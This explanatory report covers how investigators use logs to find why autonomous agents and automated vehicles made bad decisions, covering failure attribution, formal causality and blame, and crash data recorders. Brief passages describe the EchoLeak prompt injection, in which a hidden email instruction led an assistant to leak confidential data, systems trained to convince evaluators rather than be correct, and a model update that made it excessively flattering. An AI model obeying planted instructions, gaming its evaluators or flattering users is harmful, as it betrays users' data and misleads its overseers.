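# Finding out from logs why an autonomous agent made a bad decision

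## What an agent's logs hold and what investigators ask of them

An autonomous agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions with little or no human approval of each one. Examples include automated cars, care robots, and the software agents that developers build by giving a large language model (the kind of program behind a chatbot) tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a payment account. When an agent does harm, investigators usually start with its log, the time-ordered record of its inputs, its outputs and what happened around it. The log of a single run of a language-model agent is also called a transcript.

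### The decision loop and its records

Winfield, Winkle and colleagues write in *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) that every robot collects sense data, runs an internal decision process on it and sends commands to its motors. They acknowledge that this simplifies a complex set of connected systems. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan divide the process more finely for software agents, which repeat a loop of observation, understanding, decision-making and action.

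Ezell and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that has to add card payments to a web application. If the agent overlooks an existing route in the code and plans a duplicate, that is a failure of observation. If it misses that a subscription means billing the customer repeatedly, that is a failure of understanding. Building its own card form when a safer ready-made one exists is a bad decision, and leaving out the error handling is bad execution. These labels describe flaws visible in the agent's output. Ezell and colleagues insist that using them does not imply that the agent thinks as a person does.

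In a self-driving car, separate programs handle the stages. *ACAV* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) describes how this works in Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. One module works out where the car is, another detects obstacles, a third predicts where they will go, a fourth plans a path and speed, and a fifth converts the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. The modules exchange messages over named channels, so a recording of the channels contains separate entries for what the car detected, predicted and planned.

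In a language-model agent, one model often interprets its input and decides what to do in a single stretch of text, with no clear division between the two. Ordinary code around the model, called the scaffolding, assembles that input and passes the model's commands to the tools.

| Part of the loop | Automated vehicle | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Destination, route, map | Developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), user's request, list of tools |
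| Observing | Camera images, laser scans, satellite positioning; the car's own position and speed | Messages, web pages, files, emails and tool results in the model's input |
| Understanding | Detected objects, colour of the traffic signal, predicted paths of other road users | Reasoning text, where the developer keeps it |
| Deciding | Choices such as "overtake" or "yield"; planned path with speeds | Reasoning text; the tool and the arguments that the model selects |
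| Acting | Steering, throttle and brake commands | Tool calls, replies to the user, messages to other agents |
| Faults | Lost position, objects that are not there, takeovers by the human driver | Error codes from tools, scaffolding logs |
| Circumstances | Timestamps, steering angle, brake state | Timestamps, model version, randomness settings |

The table lists what developers can record, not what the law requires them to keep. *Mutual Benefit* (2024), a study of vehicle data, reports that safety drivers in test vehicles write down some of the faults in the table by hand, including times when the car registers an object that the driver can see is not there.

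The reasoning text, or chain of thought, that a language model writes before it acts is the log entry most likely to mislead. Investigators should still read it, because it can contain a false assumption or openly state a bad plan. But as Ezell and colleagues warn, it does not always match the computation that produced the action. A planned path in a car's log is different because the control module actually uses it.

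Missing inputs are a more common problem. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs by teams of language-model agents that records what each agent wrote but not the input it received. They judged that in at least 21% of the cases, a developer could not reliably locate the failure from such a log. Even a full transcript has gaps. For example, a log made up of screenshots from an agent's browser may not show whether the user accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session.

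### Four questions

According to Winfield and colleagues, accident investigators ask what happened and why, in order to prevent a repeat. People who debug software add a question between those two: at which step did things go wrong? Courts, insurers and the injured want to know who is responsible. Winfield and colleagues work through an invented case that shows how different the answers to these four questions can be, though the questions are easy to confuse.

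Rose, an elderly woman with an assistance robot, falls in her kitchen. A neighbour finds her on the floor, and the robot, which should have called for help, is wandering about the flat. The robot's recorder shows that over the previous 24 hours the robot kept losing its connection to the hub that links the flat's sensors, its camera and other navigation sensors produced bad data, and it asked aloud for help with the connection several times. The recorder has no entry for the fall. Rose herself explained that she had climbed on a chair to reach a cupboard.

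The robot's response to the lost connection is a good candidate for the step that went wrong. It spoke to Rose, who probably did not understand the problem, when it should have alerted an engineer. Explaining why the alarm failed requires facts that no log held. A cleaner told the investigators that she wiped the robot down with disinfectant, as the retirement complex required, and this almost certainly impaired its sensors. The designers had also made every route to an alarm depend on the hub, including Rose's alarm bracelet, which she had forgotten to put on. The question of who is responsible remains open. The investigators conclude that the robot did not cause the fall, and they recommend a backup connection over the mobile network, among other repairs.

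Safety investigators deliberately avoid assigning blame. Aviation rules bar the use of material from major accident investigations to punish individuals or pursue legal claims, and airlines and hospitals keep their internal safety teams separate from discipline so that staff will speak openly. An investigation may therefore explain very well why something happened but, by design, be no help in deciding who is to blame.

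Of the four questions, the one about which step caused the failure looks the most mechanical. For language-model agents, identifying the responsible agent and the step that decided the failure is called failure attribution. *Agent System Operations* (2026), a survey, describes a typical case in which one agent changes the format of some data, then a second agent's call to an outside service fails, and so does a third agent's check. The log contains three abnormal steps, but only the first is the cause. Language models that read such logs often pick the wrong step. In *AgentTrace* (2026), a language model tested on 550 logs made 173 errors in identifying the root cause, and in 47.4% of them it chose the step where the failure became visible.

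There is also some disagreement about what counts as a correct answer. Suppose an agent invents a fact, and two steps later a second agent, whose job is to catch invented facts, lets it through. Chen and colleagues assign the failure to the second agent, because the run was still recoverable until then. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) instructs its judging model to find the first point at which the run departs from what an ideal agent would have done, which puts the first agent at fault. The two rules differ in what they count as a cause, so no one can settle the disagreement without first defining the term.

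### Where bad decisions come from

Knowing which step went wrong does not explain why it went wrong. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) sorts agent failures by how they appear: reasoning without essential information, repeating a step in a loop, stopping before the task is complete, and choosing an action that contradicts the reasoning just written. These labels are useful, but an agent may stop early because a tool broke or because someone told it to, and the last lines of the two logs could look much alike.

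A bad decision can come from an ordinary fault in software or hardware. *AgentFixer* (2026), which describes diagnostic tools for agents, reports a log in which two agents failed to add up the items in an Amazon shopping cart because they had no access to the tools the task required. The model's judgement is hardly in question here. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* classifies a broken environment, a bad tool or a dropped instruction as a fault outside the model, even if the agent also handled it clumsily.

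An agent can perceive or infer something wrongly while every component is running. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) describes a simulated drive in which Apollo failed to detect a pedestrian for a few frames and planned a new path without taking the pedestrian into account. The planner worked correctly, but its input was wrong. An investigator can catch this kind of error by comparing the list of detected objects with the raw camera images, if someone kept the images.

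People also specify tasks badly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term "goal misspecification" for cases where a developer or user gives a goal that is an imperfect proxy for the one they have in mind. In an experiment it cites, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were correct, without making them correct more often. A log from such a system can show an agent doing exactly what its training rewarded.

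An attacker can also cause a bad decision through prompt injection, which means planting text in material the agent will read so that the agent treats it as an instruction. Researchers found a weakness of this kind, EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025. An email with hidden instructions could lead the assistant to reveal confidential data without any action by the user.

The last source is a learned tendency to pursue a goal the developers did not want. This can happen even when they specified the goal correctly. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes programs that competently pursue the wrong goal because it happened to earn good results in training. In the standard example, an agent's training levels always had a coin in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. A log of that run would contain no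 error message or sign of confusion. To tell whether the agent had learned to go to the coin or to that place, an investigator needs other runs with the coin somewhere else.

Real cases often combine these causes. In EchoLeak, an attacker could write an email that the scaffolding would not filter and the model would obey. Calling this "an attack" is accurate but omits the failures in the scaffolding and the model, which Microsoft could repair.

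The word "malicious" can cause confusion because it can describe an outsider or the agent itself. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues of Google DeepMind (2025) distinguish risks by who the adversary is. In misuse, the adversary is the user. In misalignment, it is the AI system, which knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. They use "knowingly" very broadly, to include even an instinctive bias left by training. In a mistake, there is no adversary. For example, an agent running a power grid might overload a line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance. The author of a poisoned email has no obvious place in this scheme, being neither user nor AI. *JANUS* (2026), a study of agent safety, accounts for that person by classifying unsafe behaviour according to whether it starts with the user, the environment or the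 agent.

If a transcript shows an agent sending private files to a stranger, the cause may be a malicious user or outsider, or misaligned conduct by the agent, or there may have been no malice at all. "Attacker" is the better word for a person who feeds the agent harmful input, and "misaligned conduct" is the better term for harm that comes from the agent's own learned goals.

### Reading the log afterwards or as it grows

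Offline analysis works on the log after the event. For example, Sun and colleagues analysed a 17-second recording of a simulated crash in which Apollo drove a car through an intersection. Their program cut the recording to the 4 seconds relevant to the crash, then searched those for causes. Apollo had failed to predict the path of one car and so chose to overtake another. By the time it predicted the path correctly and chose to yield, its car was doing 39 km/h with less than 14 metres to spare, and it was too late to avoid the crash.

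Online analysis reads the log as the system writes it, early enough to change what the agent does next. *A Survey of Runtime Monitoring Instrumentation Techniques* (Cassar, Francalanza and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a rule that nobody may make a transaction before logging in. A monitor halts the component that requests a transaction, looks for an earlier login and releases the component only if it finds one. A monitor that never halts anything causes less delay, but it may find the violation after the component has moved on, too late to prevent it.

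Offline analysis can use the whole record and read it backwards if necessary. An online monitor has only the events so far, so *Runtime Verification*, a set of lecture notes (Bollig, 2026), allows it three verdicts: the rule holds, the rule is broken, or the answer is not yet known.

Both fail on some faults. Bollig imagines a machine whose observer sees only the signal *p* at every step. If a hidden fault leaves the signal at *p* forever, no observer can tell the faulty machine from the healthy one, however long the record. The observer will eventually detect a fault that always leads to a different signal, *r*, but there is no guarantee of when. In the first case, more analysis won't help, and the only remedy is to record something else.

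### Why learned systems resist diagnosis

With ordinary software, an investigator can hope to trace a failure to a line of code, and this happens with automated vehicles too. *ROCAS* (2024), another study of Apollo, describes a simulated accident in which the car failed to yield and hit a truck at 10 km/h. The cause was which of two angles the program used in a calculation.

A learned system has no such line. Its behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers that training has adjusted, and nobody wrote any one of them to mean "yield to trucks". Even the developer, with full access to the system, may be unsure why it behaved as it did. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues quote the company's explanation that several changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, may have caused the problem in combination.

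Chen and colleagues point out that older fault-finding methods also assume components behave in a largely deterministic way. Language models usually pick each next word partly at random, so the same input can produce a good answer on one run and a bad one on another. One successful re-run therefore does not rule out the suspected step as the cause. This randomness is also why Ezell and colleagues want incident reports to include the exact model version and the randomness settings.

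The harm may also appear long after the error. Chen and colleagues tested an automated method of failure attribution on Magentic-One, a team of agents under a central planner whose runs averaged about 29 calls to a language model. The method found the decisive step 52% of the time when it fell in the last third of the run, but only 8% of the time when it fell in the first third. They think a plausible reason is that a bad plan does not look bad until work built on it fails. In the two other systems they tested, accuracy stayed fairly stable from early steps to late ones, so early errors are not always harder for the method to find.

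## When a logged event counts as a cause

Scientists mostly look for general causal claims, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. Accident investigators ask what caused a particular event, such as whether faulty brakes, rather than rain or the driver's drunkenness, caused a crash. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, calls this second kind of causation actual causality and notes that it has proved notoriously difficult to define.

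### The but-for test

Suppose a shop lets a language-model agent pay refunds. The shop has cut its refund limit from 500 euros to 50, but nobody has updated the policy file that the agent reads. A separate program, the approval checker, normally blocks any refund above the current limit, but it is down this morning. A customer asks for a 400-euro refund. The agent reads the file, finds a limit of 500 euros and pays.

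Under the standard legal test, called the but-for test, an event counts as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. The agent would have refused the refund if the file had been up to date, and the payment would have failed if the checker had been working, so the outdated file and the broken checker both pass. So do the customer's request and the shop's decision to let software pay refunds. The test doesn't rank these causes, so an investigator who reports a single root cause has chosen it on other grounds.

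Suppose the agent also reads a staff handbook that gives the same outdated limit, and it uses the higher figure when the two documents disagree. Correcting only one document would not stop the payment, because the agent would still follow the other. Only the checker still passes the but-for test. Neither document does, even though the agent would have refused to pay if both had been correct.

### The Halpern-Pearl definition

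The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition in 2001 that handles such cases. They revised it in 2005, and Halpern simplified it in 2015. All three versions start from a model, which is a list of variables with an equation for each one that fixes its value from the others. For the refund, let *F* be 1 if the policy file is out of date, *H* be 1 if the handbook is, *C* be 1 if the checker is down, and *P* be 1 if the agent pays. Then:

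*P* = (*F* or *H*) and *C*

Facts outside the model, such as why nobody updated the file, set the values of *F*, *H* and *C*. Halpern calls these facts the context.

Under the 2015 version, an event or set of events is a cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The suspected cause and the outcome both happened.
2. The outcome would not have happened if the suspected cause had been different, while some of the other variables (possibly none) stay frozen at the values they really had.
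3. No smaller part of the suspected cause meets the first two conditions.

Halpern writes the second condition as (*M*, *u*) ⊨ [*X* ← *x*′, *W* ← *w*]¬*φ*. This means that in model *M* and context *u*, the outcome *φ* becomes false if we change the suspected cause *X* to another value *x*′ and hold the variables *W* at their actual values *w*. The third condition excludes irrelevant parts of a cause. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

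Neither the policy file nor the handbook meets the second condition alone, but the two together do. Neither can be left out, so the pair is a cause of the payment and each document is part of a cause, while the checker is a cause by itself.

The 2001 and 2005 versions give a different answer for the documents. They allow the investigator to suppose that other variables had values they did not actually have. If the handbook had been correct, the payment would have depended on the policy file, so the file is a cause in its own right, and by the same argument so is the handbook. Halpern sees merit in both answers. He gave up the older rule partly because it also admits some strange causes. In one of his examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote into coffee that an assassin has decided not to poison. The older versions make the antidote a cause of the victim's survival, because survival would have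 depended on it if the coffee had been poisoned. Under the 2015 version, the antidote is at most part of a cause, together with the assassin's decision. Halpern writes that he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one, and that the best anyone can do is show that a definition is useful.

The freezing in the second condition matters when one cause takes effect before another can. Suppose the agent stops reading as soon as it finds a document that allows the refund. It opens the policy file, finds 500 and never opens the handbook. If the file had been correct, the agent would have gone on to the handbook and paid anyway, so the file fails the but-for test. But an investigator can add a variable for whether the agent relied on the handbook and freeze it at its actual value, "no". With that variable frozen, correcting the file prevents the payment. The file is therefore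 a cause by itself, and the handbook is not part of any cause.

Halpern's standard version of this case has two children throwing rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, and Billy's would have broken it a moment later. A model that records only who threw does not show whose throw broke the bottle, so it also needs variables for whose rock hit. Similarly, if a log records which documents were out of date but not which ones the agent opened, an investigator cannot tell whether the handbook contributed to the decision.

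Joint causes also make the search longer. A transcript with 100 entries contains 4,950 pairs and many more groups of three. Halpern proves that deciding whether even a single event is a cause is NP-complete, meaning that no known method is fast on every large model.

### Degrees of responsibility and blame

An all-or-nothing definition leaves out how much each cause mattered. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* defines a degree of responsibility equal to 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the suspected cause. Anything that is not a cause scores 0. This builds on the 2001 definition, which allows an investigator to suppose such changes.

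For the checker, *k* is 0, so its degree is 1. For the policy file, the handbook would first have to be correct, so *k* is 1 and the degree is 1/2. The handbook also gets 1/2. In Chockler and Halpern's example, a candidate wins an election 11–0. Five other voters must switch before any one vote matters, so each vote has a degree of 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each winning vote has a degree of 1.

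The degrees of responsibility need not add up to 1. According to Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, they qualitatively match how people allocate responsibility. But the measure uses only the smallest set of changes that would make each cause matter. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) gives an example in which reversing the outcome requires player 3 together with either player 1 or player 2. All three players score 1/2, even though player 3 is in both pairs.

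That paper proposes a measure based on the Shapley value, a way of dividing credit among the members of a group. In the refund case, if engineers corrected the policy file, the handbook and the checker one at a time in a random order, the credit would go to whichever correction first stopped the payment. The checker gets the credit in four of the six possible orders and each document in one, so the checker's share is 2/3 and each document's is 1/6. These figures are shares, so they suit a dispute over how to divide a bill. They can't be compared with the shares from a different accident, whereas Chockler and Halpern's degrees are meant to allow that comparison.

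The degree also depends on how the investigator models the agent. If the agent opened only the policy file, the file's degree is 1 as long as the investigator can assume that the agent would have ignored the handbook. If the investigator can't assume this because it contradicts how the agent works, the degree falls to 1/2.

Neither measure takes account of what anyone knew, so Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame. This is a person's average degree of responsibility across the situations they thought possible before acting, weighted by how likely they thought each one was. Suppose a technician switched the checker off for maintenance, knew that a request for 400 euros was coming, and thought there was a 1 in 10 chance that the agent was working from an old limit. Switching off the checker would have a degree of responsibility of 1 if the limit was old and 0 otherwise, so the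 technician's degree of blame is 1/10.

A lawyer might reply that the technician should have looked at the documents first. Chockler and Halpern allow for this, since the same calculation can use what the person ought to have known. They add that legal theories have variously used the person's actual beliefs before the event, the beliefs the person should have had, and the beliefs held afterwards. Their definitions leave out the person's intentions and other options, both of which they consider necessary for a moral judgement.

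### The decisive error step

People who build benchmarks for failure attribution want one answer for each log. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the Who&When collection, treats a run as a series of actions, each taken by one agent. A mistaken action is a decisive error if replacing it with a correct one would turn the failure into a success, with the earlier steps unchanged and the later ones "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". If several actions qualify, the earliest is the decisive error step, and the answer is that step and the agent that took it.

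In the refund example with only the policy file, the agent opens the file, asks the checker for approval, gets an error and pays. An annotator could reasonably say the agent made one mistake by relying on the file without looking at its date and another by paying without approval. Correcting either mistake would have prevented the payment, so both are decisive errors, and the rule selects reliance on the file because it came first. The answer therefore omits the checker, even though it also passed the but-for test. The rule can't select the employee's failure to update the file either, because that omission is not an action by an agent in the run.

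With the handbook added, which step is the decisive error depends on what "adjusted" means. If it means that the agent simply carries on from the corrected step, relying on either document is not a decisive error, because an agent that checks one properly still takes the old limit from the other. The decisive error is then the payment without approval. If "adjusted" means that the later steps become correct too, the agent also notices that the handbook is out of date, and relying on the policy file is the decisive error after all. But under this interpretation almost any early mistake can qualify, because the later corrections would be enough to make the run succeed.

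Chen and colleagues, who blame the component that should have caught the error, would instead choose the checker.

When several agents had made mistakes, the annotators selected the most severe ones, and Zhang and colleagues admit that severity can be subjective. The three annotators marked between 15% and 30% of their labels as uncertain. Labels like these are expert opinions about what would have happened, although the definition is written as if someone had made the correction and watched the result.

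### Blaming components

Computer scientists who study liability have a log and a specification for each component, but often no access to the components' internal workings. In *Causality Analysis in Contract Violation*, Gössler, Le Métayer and Raclet (2010) point out that liability requires convincing evidence of a fault and of a causal link between the fault and the damage. The link is especially hard to establish when several components were faulty. In *A general framework for blaming in component-based systems*, Gössler and Le Métayer (2015) use a single log to ask what the outcome would have been if a given component had behaved correctly.

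*Blaming in Component-Based Real-Time Systems* (Gössler and Aştefănoaei, 2014) gives the example of three processes that take turns using a shared resource. The second process takes the resource before the first has released it, and the two collide. The third also takes it too early, but no other process is using it at the time. Both the second and third processes broke their specifications, but only the second caused the collision.

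Correcting only the second process's log would make it contradict the resource's log, which still records the early access, and together the two would describe a run that could never have happened. To avoid this, Gössler and Aştefănoaei keep each suspect's log up to the point where the suspect first broke its specification. They cut from the other logs whatever could not have happened if the suspects had behaved correctly. They then consider the ways the run could have continued under the specifications. If none of these continuations breaks the safety rule, the suspects' faults caused the violation.

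In the refund case, with the rule that no payment may exceed 50 euros, the checker counts as a cause by itself under this method. The policy file alone doesn't, because the handbook would still lead to a payment, but the two documents together do. Gössler and Aştefănoaei allow a group of components to count as a cause because one supplier may be responsible for several of them. A contractor that maintained both documents could not escape blame by pointing out that neither made a difference by itself.

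The hard part is deciding how far a fault's effects spread. *Program Actions as Actual Causes* (2015) describes a counterexample in which an early version of the method missed some causes because it did not fully capture one component's effect on another. Later versions deliberately overestimate the affected part of the log. But Gössler and Aştefănoaei warn that in real-time systems, an earlier way of calculating the affected part greatly exaggerates it and so blames components that did no harm. *Programs as Actual Causes* (2015) criticises an early version for treating components as black boxes, which prevents it from constructing a run in which the faulty component interacts with the others differently from the way it did in the log. Both 2015 papers prefer to work from the programs themselves.

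The method also requires that the safety rule can be broken only if some component breaks its specification. That may hold for a pacemaker, which Gössler and Aştefănoaei used as one of their test systems, but it would be very hard to write a specification of good judgement for a language model. Sometimes no component is at fault. Farhad Arbab, of the Dutch research institute CWI, describes drones and similar agents that each act reasonably on the information they have but together produce unacceptable behaviour.

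Severin Kacianka and Alexander Pretschner, who study accountability in software, prefer the Halpern-Pearl approach. *Actual Causality Canvas*, which they wrote with Ibrahim, Klesel and colleagues, argues that explainability, accountability and responsibility all rely on a notion of actual causality, and that the Halpern-Pearl definition can supply it if someone uses it in concrete applications. The equations, known as a structural causal model, help with accountability because people can inspect and dispute them. A shop could write down the refund equation before anything goes wrong and record who controls each variable, for example the policy team for *F*, the personnel department for *H* and the operations team for *C*. But somebody has to supply the equations, and as Gössler and Aştefănoaei object, nobody can do that for black-box components known only from a single log.

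Contracts can make some of this work unnecessary. In *Apport des méthodes formelles pour l'exploitation de logs informatiques*, Astefanoaei, Gössler and colleagues describe an option where the parties agree in advance who is responsible for each type of malfunction. The shop and its software supplier might agree that the supplier bears the loss from any payment made while the checker is down. A court would then need the log to establish only that the checker was down when the payment went through.

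### Whether to look for a root cause at all

Some safety researchers think it is a mistake to search for a root cause. *The Field Guide* (2017), by Sidney Dekker, argues that accidents have no root or primary cause and instead result from several factors, each necessary but sufficient only together. The first version of the refund fits this description, since the payment depended on both the old file and the broken checker.

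The version with the handbook doesn't fit, because neither document was necessary. A looser idea from the philosopher J. L. Mackie, the INUS condition, covers it. An INUS condition is an insufficient but necessary part of a collection of factors that is itself unnecessary but sufficient for the outcome. The policy file and the broken checker form one such collection, and the handbook and the broken checker form another. A method that Jan Dul helped develop uses Mackie's idea to reconstruct individual disasters, each as a sequence of such collections.

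Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, takes the objection further. Her accident model, STAMP, attributes accidents to inadequate control as well as to failing parts. Investigators using CAST, the method based on it, ask why the existing controls, including managers and regulators, did not prevent the loss. For the refund, they would want to know who decides when a document expires and why the agent could pay while the checker was down, which the transcript is unlikely to show.

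This is a strong objection to labelling one step in a log and stopping there. But engineers still have to decide what to repair, and a list of everything that contributed is of limited help to a team with one week. Zhang et al. and Chen et al. both justify failure attribution as a guide to repairs, and neither claims that a failure has only one cause. Johnson, a computer scientist at the University of Glasgow, distinguishes causal factors from root causes. A causal factor is anything that passes the but-for test for one incident, while a root cause depends on a more general view of causality. In practice, a root cause is a condition early in the chain whose correction would have prevented this outcome and would help to prevent its recurrence, and an incident can have several. Replacing the old policy file fixes one document, but giving every document an expiry date also covers the handbook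 and future files.

Formal definitions of cause only partly help an engineer choose a repair. When the agent read both documents, the Halpern-Pearl causes corresponded to repairs that would have worked, either fixing the checker or fixing both documents. When it opened only the policy file, the file was a cause, but replacing it would not have prevented the bad decision because the agent would have turned to the handbook. To choose a repair, an engineer has to work out what would happen after the change, without holding other events fixed.

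Chockler and Halpern suggest also using their measure to find weak points before an accident. When both documents are out of date but the checker works, the checker has a degree of 1 for blocking the payment. With a second, independent checker, each would have a degree of 1/2, and either could fail without letting the payment through.

### What a log can establish by itself

Logs are most reliable for establishing the order of events, but even the order can be wrong. *Horus*, which describes a tool for analysing the logs of distributed systems, explains that sorting messages by timestamp is not enough when the machines' clocks disagree. If the policy server's clock runs two minutes fast, the merged log may show the agent reading the file after it paid, even though it read the file first. The tool records events in each machine's operating system kernel and uses them to link the separate logs.

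Knowing the correct order of events does not establish which one caused the bad decision. Gössler and Aştefănoaei stress that a component's fault may come before an accident without having caused it. A large set of logs can also show an association, such as the agent overpaying more often after reading the old file. But the server that holds the old file might also run an older version of the agent, and that version might overpay regardless of which file it reads.

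The log doesn't contain the equation, which is needed to work out what would have happened otherwise. The refund log records only one combination of values, in which both documents were out of date, the checker was down, and the agent paid. Those values fit the equation given earlier, but they also fit an agent that ignores both documents and pays whenever the checker is down, or one that always pays. Three yes-or-no conditions can combine in eight ways, so there are 256 possible rules for when the agent pays, and the log of one run rules out only half of them. To narrow down the other 128, an investigator has to examine the program or run the agent again with a corrected file. If the agent's choices are partly random, repeated runs can at best estimate the probability of necessity, which is the chance that the payment would not have happened without the old file.

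## What is recorded and how records are protected

An investigator can test an explanation only against recorded facts. For most accidents, regulators and manufacturers decided what to record years earlier, often with a human driver in mind. Cars have the most detailed recording rules.

### Event data recorders

Nearly every new car in the United States has an event data recorder (EDR), a device that stores a few seconds of driving data around a crash. *Event Data Recorders* (2024), a rule from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, describes how it works. The recorder continually overwrites a small temporary memory. If the car's speed changes by 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, or an airbag goes off, the recorder copies the contents to permanent memory. A capacitor supplies the power, because the crash may cut off the battery.

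The US rules for EDRs, known as Part 563, date from 2006. They don't require manufacturers to install an EDR, but any EDR they cover must record 15 items, survive standard crash tests and be readable with a tool that outsiders can buy. Three of the items describe the driving before the crash: the car's speed, the position of the throttle or accelerator pedal, and whether the brake was on. Some EDRs also store engine speed, steering, and the activity of the anti-lock brakes and stability control.

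Part 563 originally required these readings twice a second for the last 5 seconds before a crash. A Virginia Tech study for NHTSA found that this was often too short. The recorders missed the start of the driver's steering in 64% of intersection crashes, 80% of rear-end crashes and 88% of crashes in which the car left the road. Using data from instrumented cars in everyday traffic, the researchers estimated that 20 seconds would capture the driver's actions in 90% of cases, or 12.3 seconds if intersections were excluded.

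The 2024 rule therefore requires 20 seconds of data at 10 readings a second. This increases the stored values for the three required items from 33 to 603, which takes about 0.57 kilobytes of extra memory. The higher rate helps because a driver can press and release the brake in less than half a second, between two readings of an older recorder. The timing is still imprecise, because a reading labelled "one second before the crash" may come from any moment between 1.1 seconds before the impact and the impact itself. A car at 50 km/h covers about 15 metres in that time.

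Investigators will be working with 5-second recordings for a long time because the new standard is being phased in. Manufacturers were supposed to comply from September 2027, but after they objected, NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) moved the start to 1 September 2028. From that date, 25% of the EDR-equipped vehicles that a manufacturer builds must meet the standard. The share rises to 50% and 75% in the next two years and reaches 100% on 1 September 2031. Small manufacturers have until 2032, and companies that alter vehicles or build them in stages have until 2033.

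The delay shows how little control a regulator has over a voluntary device. Manufacturers had warned that they might switch off EDRs they could not redesign in time. NHTSA wrote in 2024 that it did not share this concern, but in 2026 it cited the same risk as a reason for the slower schedule.

Some organizations doubt that the extra seconds are worth recording. General Motors told NHTSA that 8 seconds was more than enough, and SAE International, which writes engineering standards, said the additional data would almost always show a car in a steady state. Its *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021) also recommends 5 seconds for recorders in automated vehicles. The Virginia Tech study measured the actions of human drivers, and its figures are good evidence that the extra seconds are worth recording when a person is driving.

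For an automated driving decision, a recording's length may matter less than its content. In the simulated intersection crash that Sun and colleagues analysed, the relevant part of the recording lasted only 4 seconds. Even an old EDR would have recorded for long enough, but it would have captured only the car's speed and braking, not the failed prediction that led to them.

### Who or what was driving

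The table compares an EDR with two other kinds of record. A data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) records when the automated system was in control and when it prompted the driver to take over. The last column applies if the developer kept the messages between the parts of the driving software, as in recordings of Baidu's Apollo.

| Question | EDR under Part 563 | DSSAD event entries | Developer's software log |
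|---|---|---|---|
| How fast was the car going? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Was the brake on? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Was the automated system driving? | No required item | Yes | Yes |
| Did it ask the driver to take over? | No required item | Yes | Yes |
| Which objects did the software detect? | No | No | Yes |
| Where did it expect them to go? | No | No | Yes |
| Which path did it plan? | No | No | Yes |

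If a car drives into a pedestrian at a steady 40 km/h, its EDR shows a constant speed and no braking. That record could come from software that never detected the pedestrian, software that detected the pedestrian but predicted the wrong path, a planner that made a bad choice despite having correct information, or a human driver who was looking at a phone.

A car's event data recorder (EDR) might not save anything when the car hits a pedestrian or cyclist, because the car may slow by less than the 8 km/h threshold for recording. A 1,500 kg car that hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 40 km/h slows by only about 2 km/h, even if it carries the pedestrian along. *Investigating Accidents Involving Highly Automated Vehicles*, a study from the German insurer Allianz, reports that even fatal collisions with pedestrians and cyclists on urban roads rarely reach the threshold. Airbags went off in fewer than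 3% of the claims it considered. The UN working group on vehicle recorders is discussing a separate trigger for such collisions, according to its papers on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major transport accidents, depended on Tesla's own data to establish that the company's Autopilot system was on in a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016. The car had no conventional event data recorder (EDR), but Claims Journal's *Tesla Crashes Highlight ‘Black Box’ Challenge for Investigations* (2020) quotes the NTSB's conclusion that an EDR would not have helped. The 15 items an EDR is required to record were not enough to determine "who/what controlled an automated vehicle at the time of a crash".

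In 2017 the NTSB asked the government to define the data that investigators need for such crashes. Its *Response NHTSA NPRM Event Data Recorders* (2022) welcomed the longer recordings but complained that they barely addressed this request. The NTSB wanted EDRs to store the status of adaptive cruise control, lane centring, automatic emergency braking and driver monitoring. It was most concerned about partial automation, in which the car steers and controls its speed but a person must supervise it. Developers of fully automated cars usually record a great deal for their own purposes, while a partly automated car may store little beyond the standard EDR items.

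NHTSA agreed that such data might be useful but ruled it out of scope because Congress had asked only how long EDRs should record. This is a fair reading of the mandate, but it means US regulators spent years improving the recording of speed and braking without requiring a record of whether a computer controlled them.

### Recorders for automated driving

Unlike an EDR, a DSSAD records events even when there is no crash. Kreutner and colleagues list the events it should store with a time and location: activation of the automated system, a request for the driver to take over, the driver's takeover, an emergency manoeuvre to bring the car to a safe state, and a system error. In their example, a driver receives a speeding fine for a stretch of motorway on which the car was driving itself. An EDR would have kept nothing because there was no collision, but a DSSAD's records could clear the driver.

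UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires a Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD). China has a mandatory standard, GB 44497-2024, for data recorders in automated vehicles. IEEE 1616.1-2023, a standard from an engineers' association, covers vehicles that drive themselves without a person supervising for at least part of a journey. The association's vehicle group asked NHTSA to adopt it, but NHTSA declined in 2026 because the request went beyond the rule under discussion.

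DSSAD entries are most useful for reconstructing a handover. According to TRL's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, a British summary of the new rules, they let an investigator assess whether the system followed the correct procedure when it had to fall back to a safe state. In the pedestrian example, an investigator could use them to rule out the driver with the phone if the automated system was on, but not to distinguish between the three software failures.

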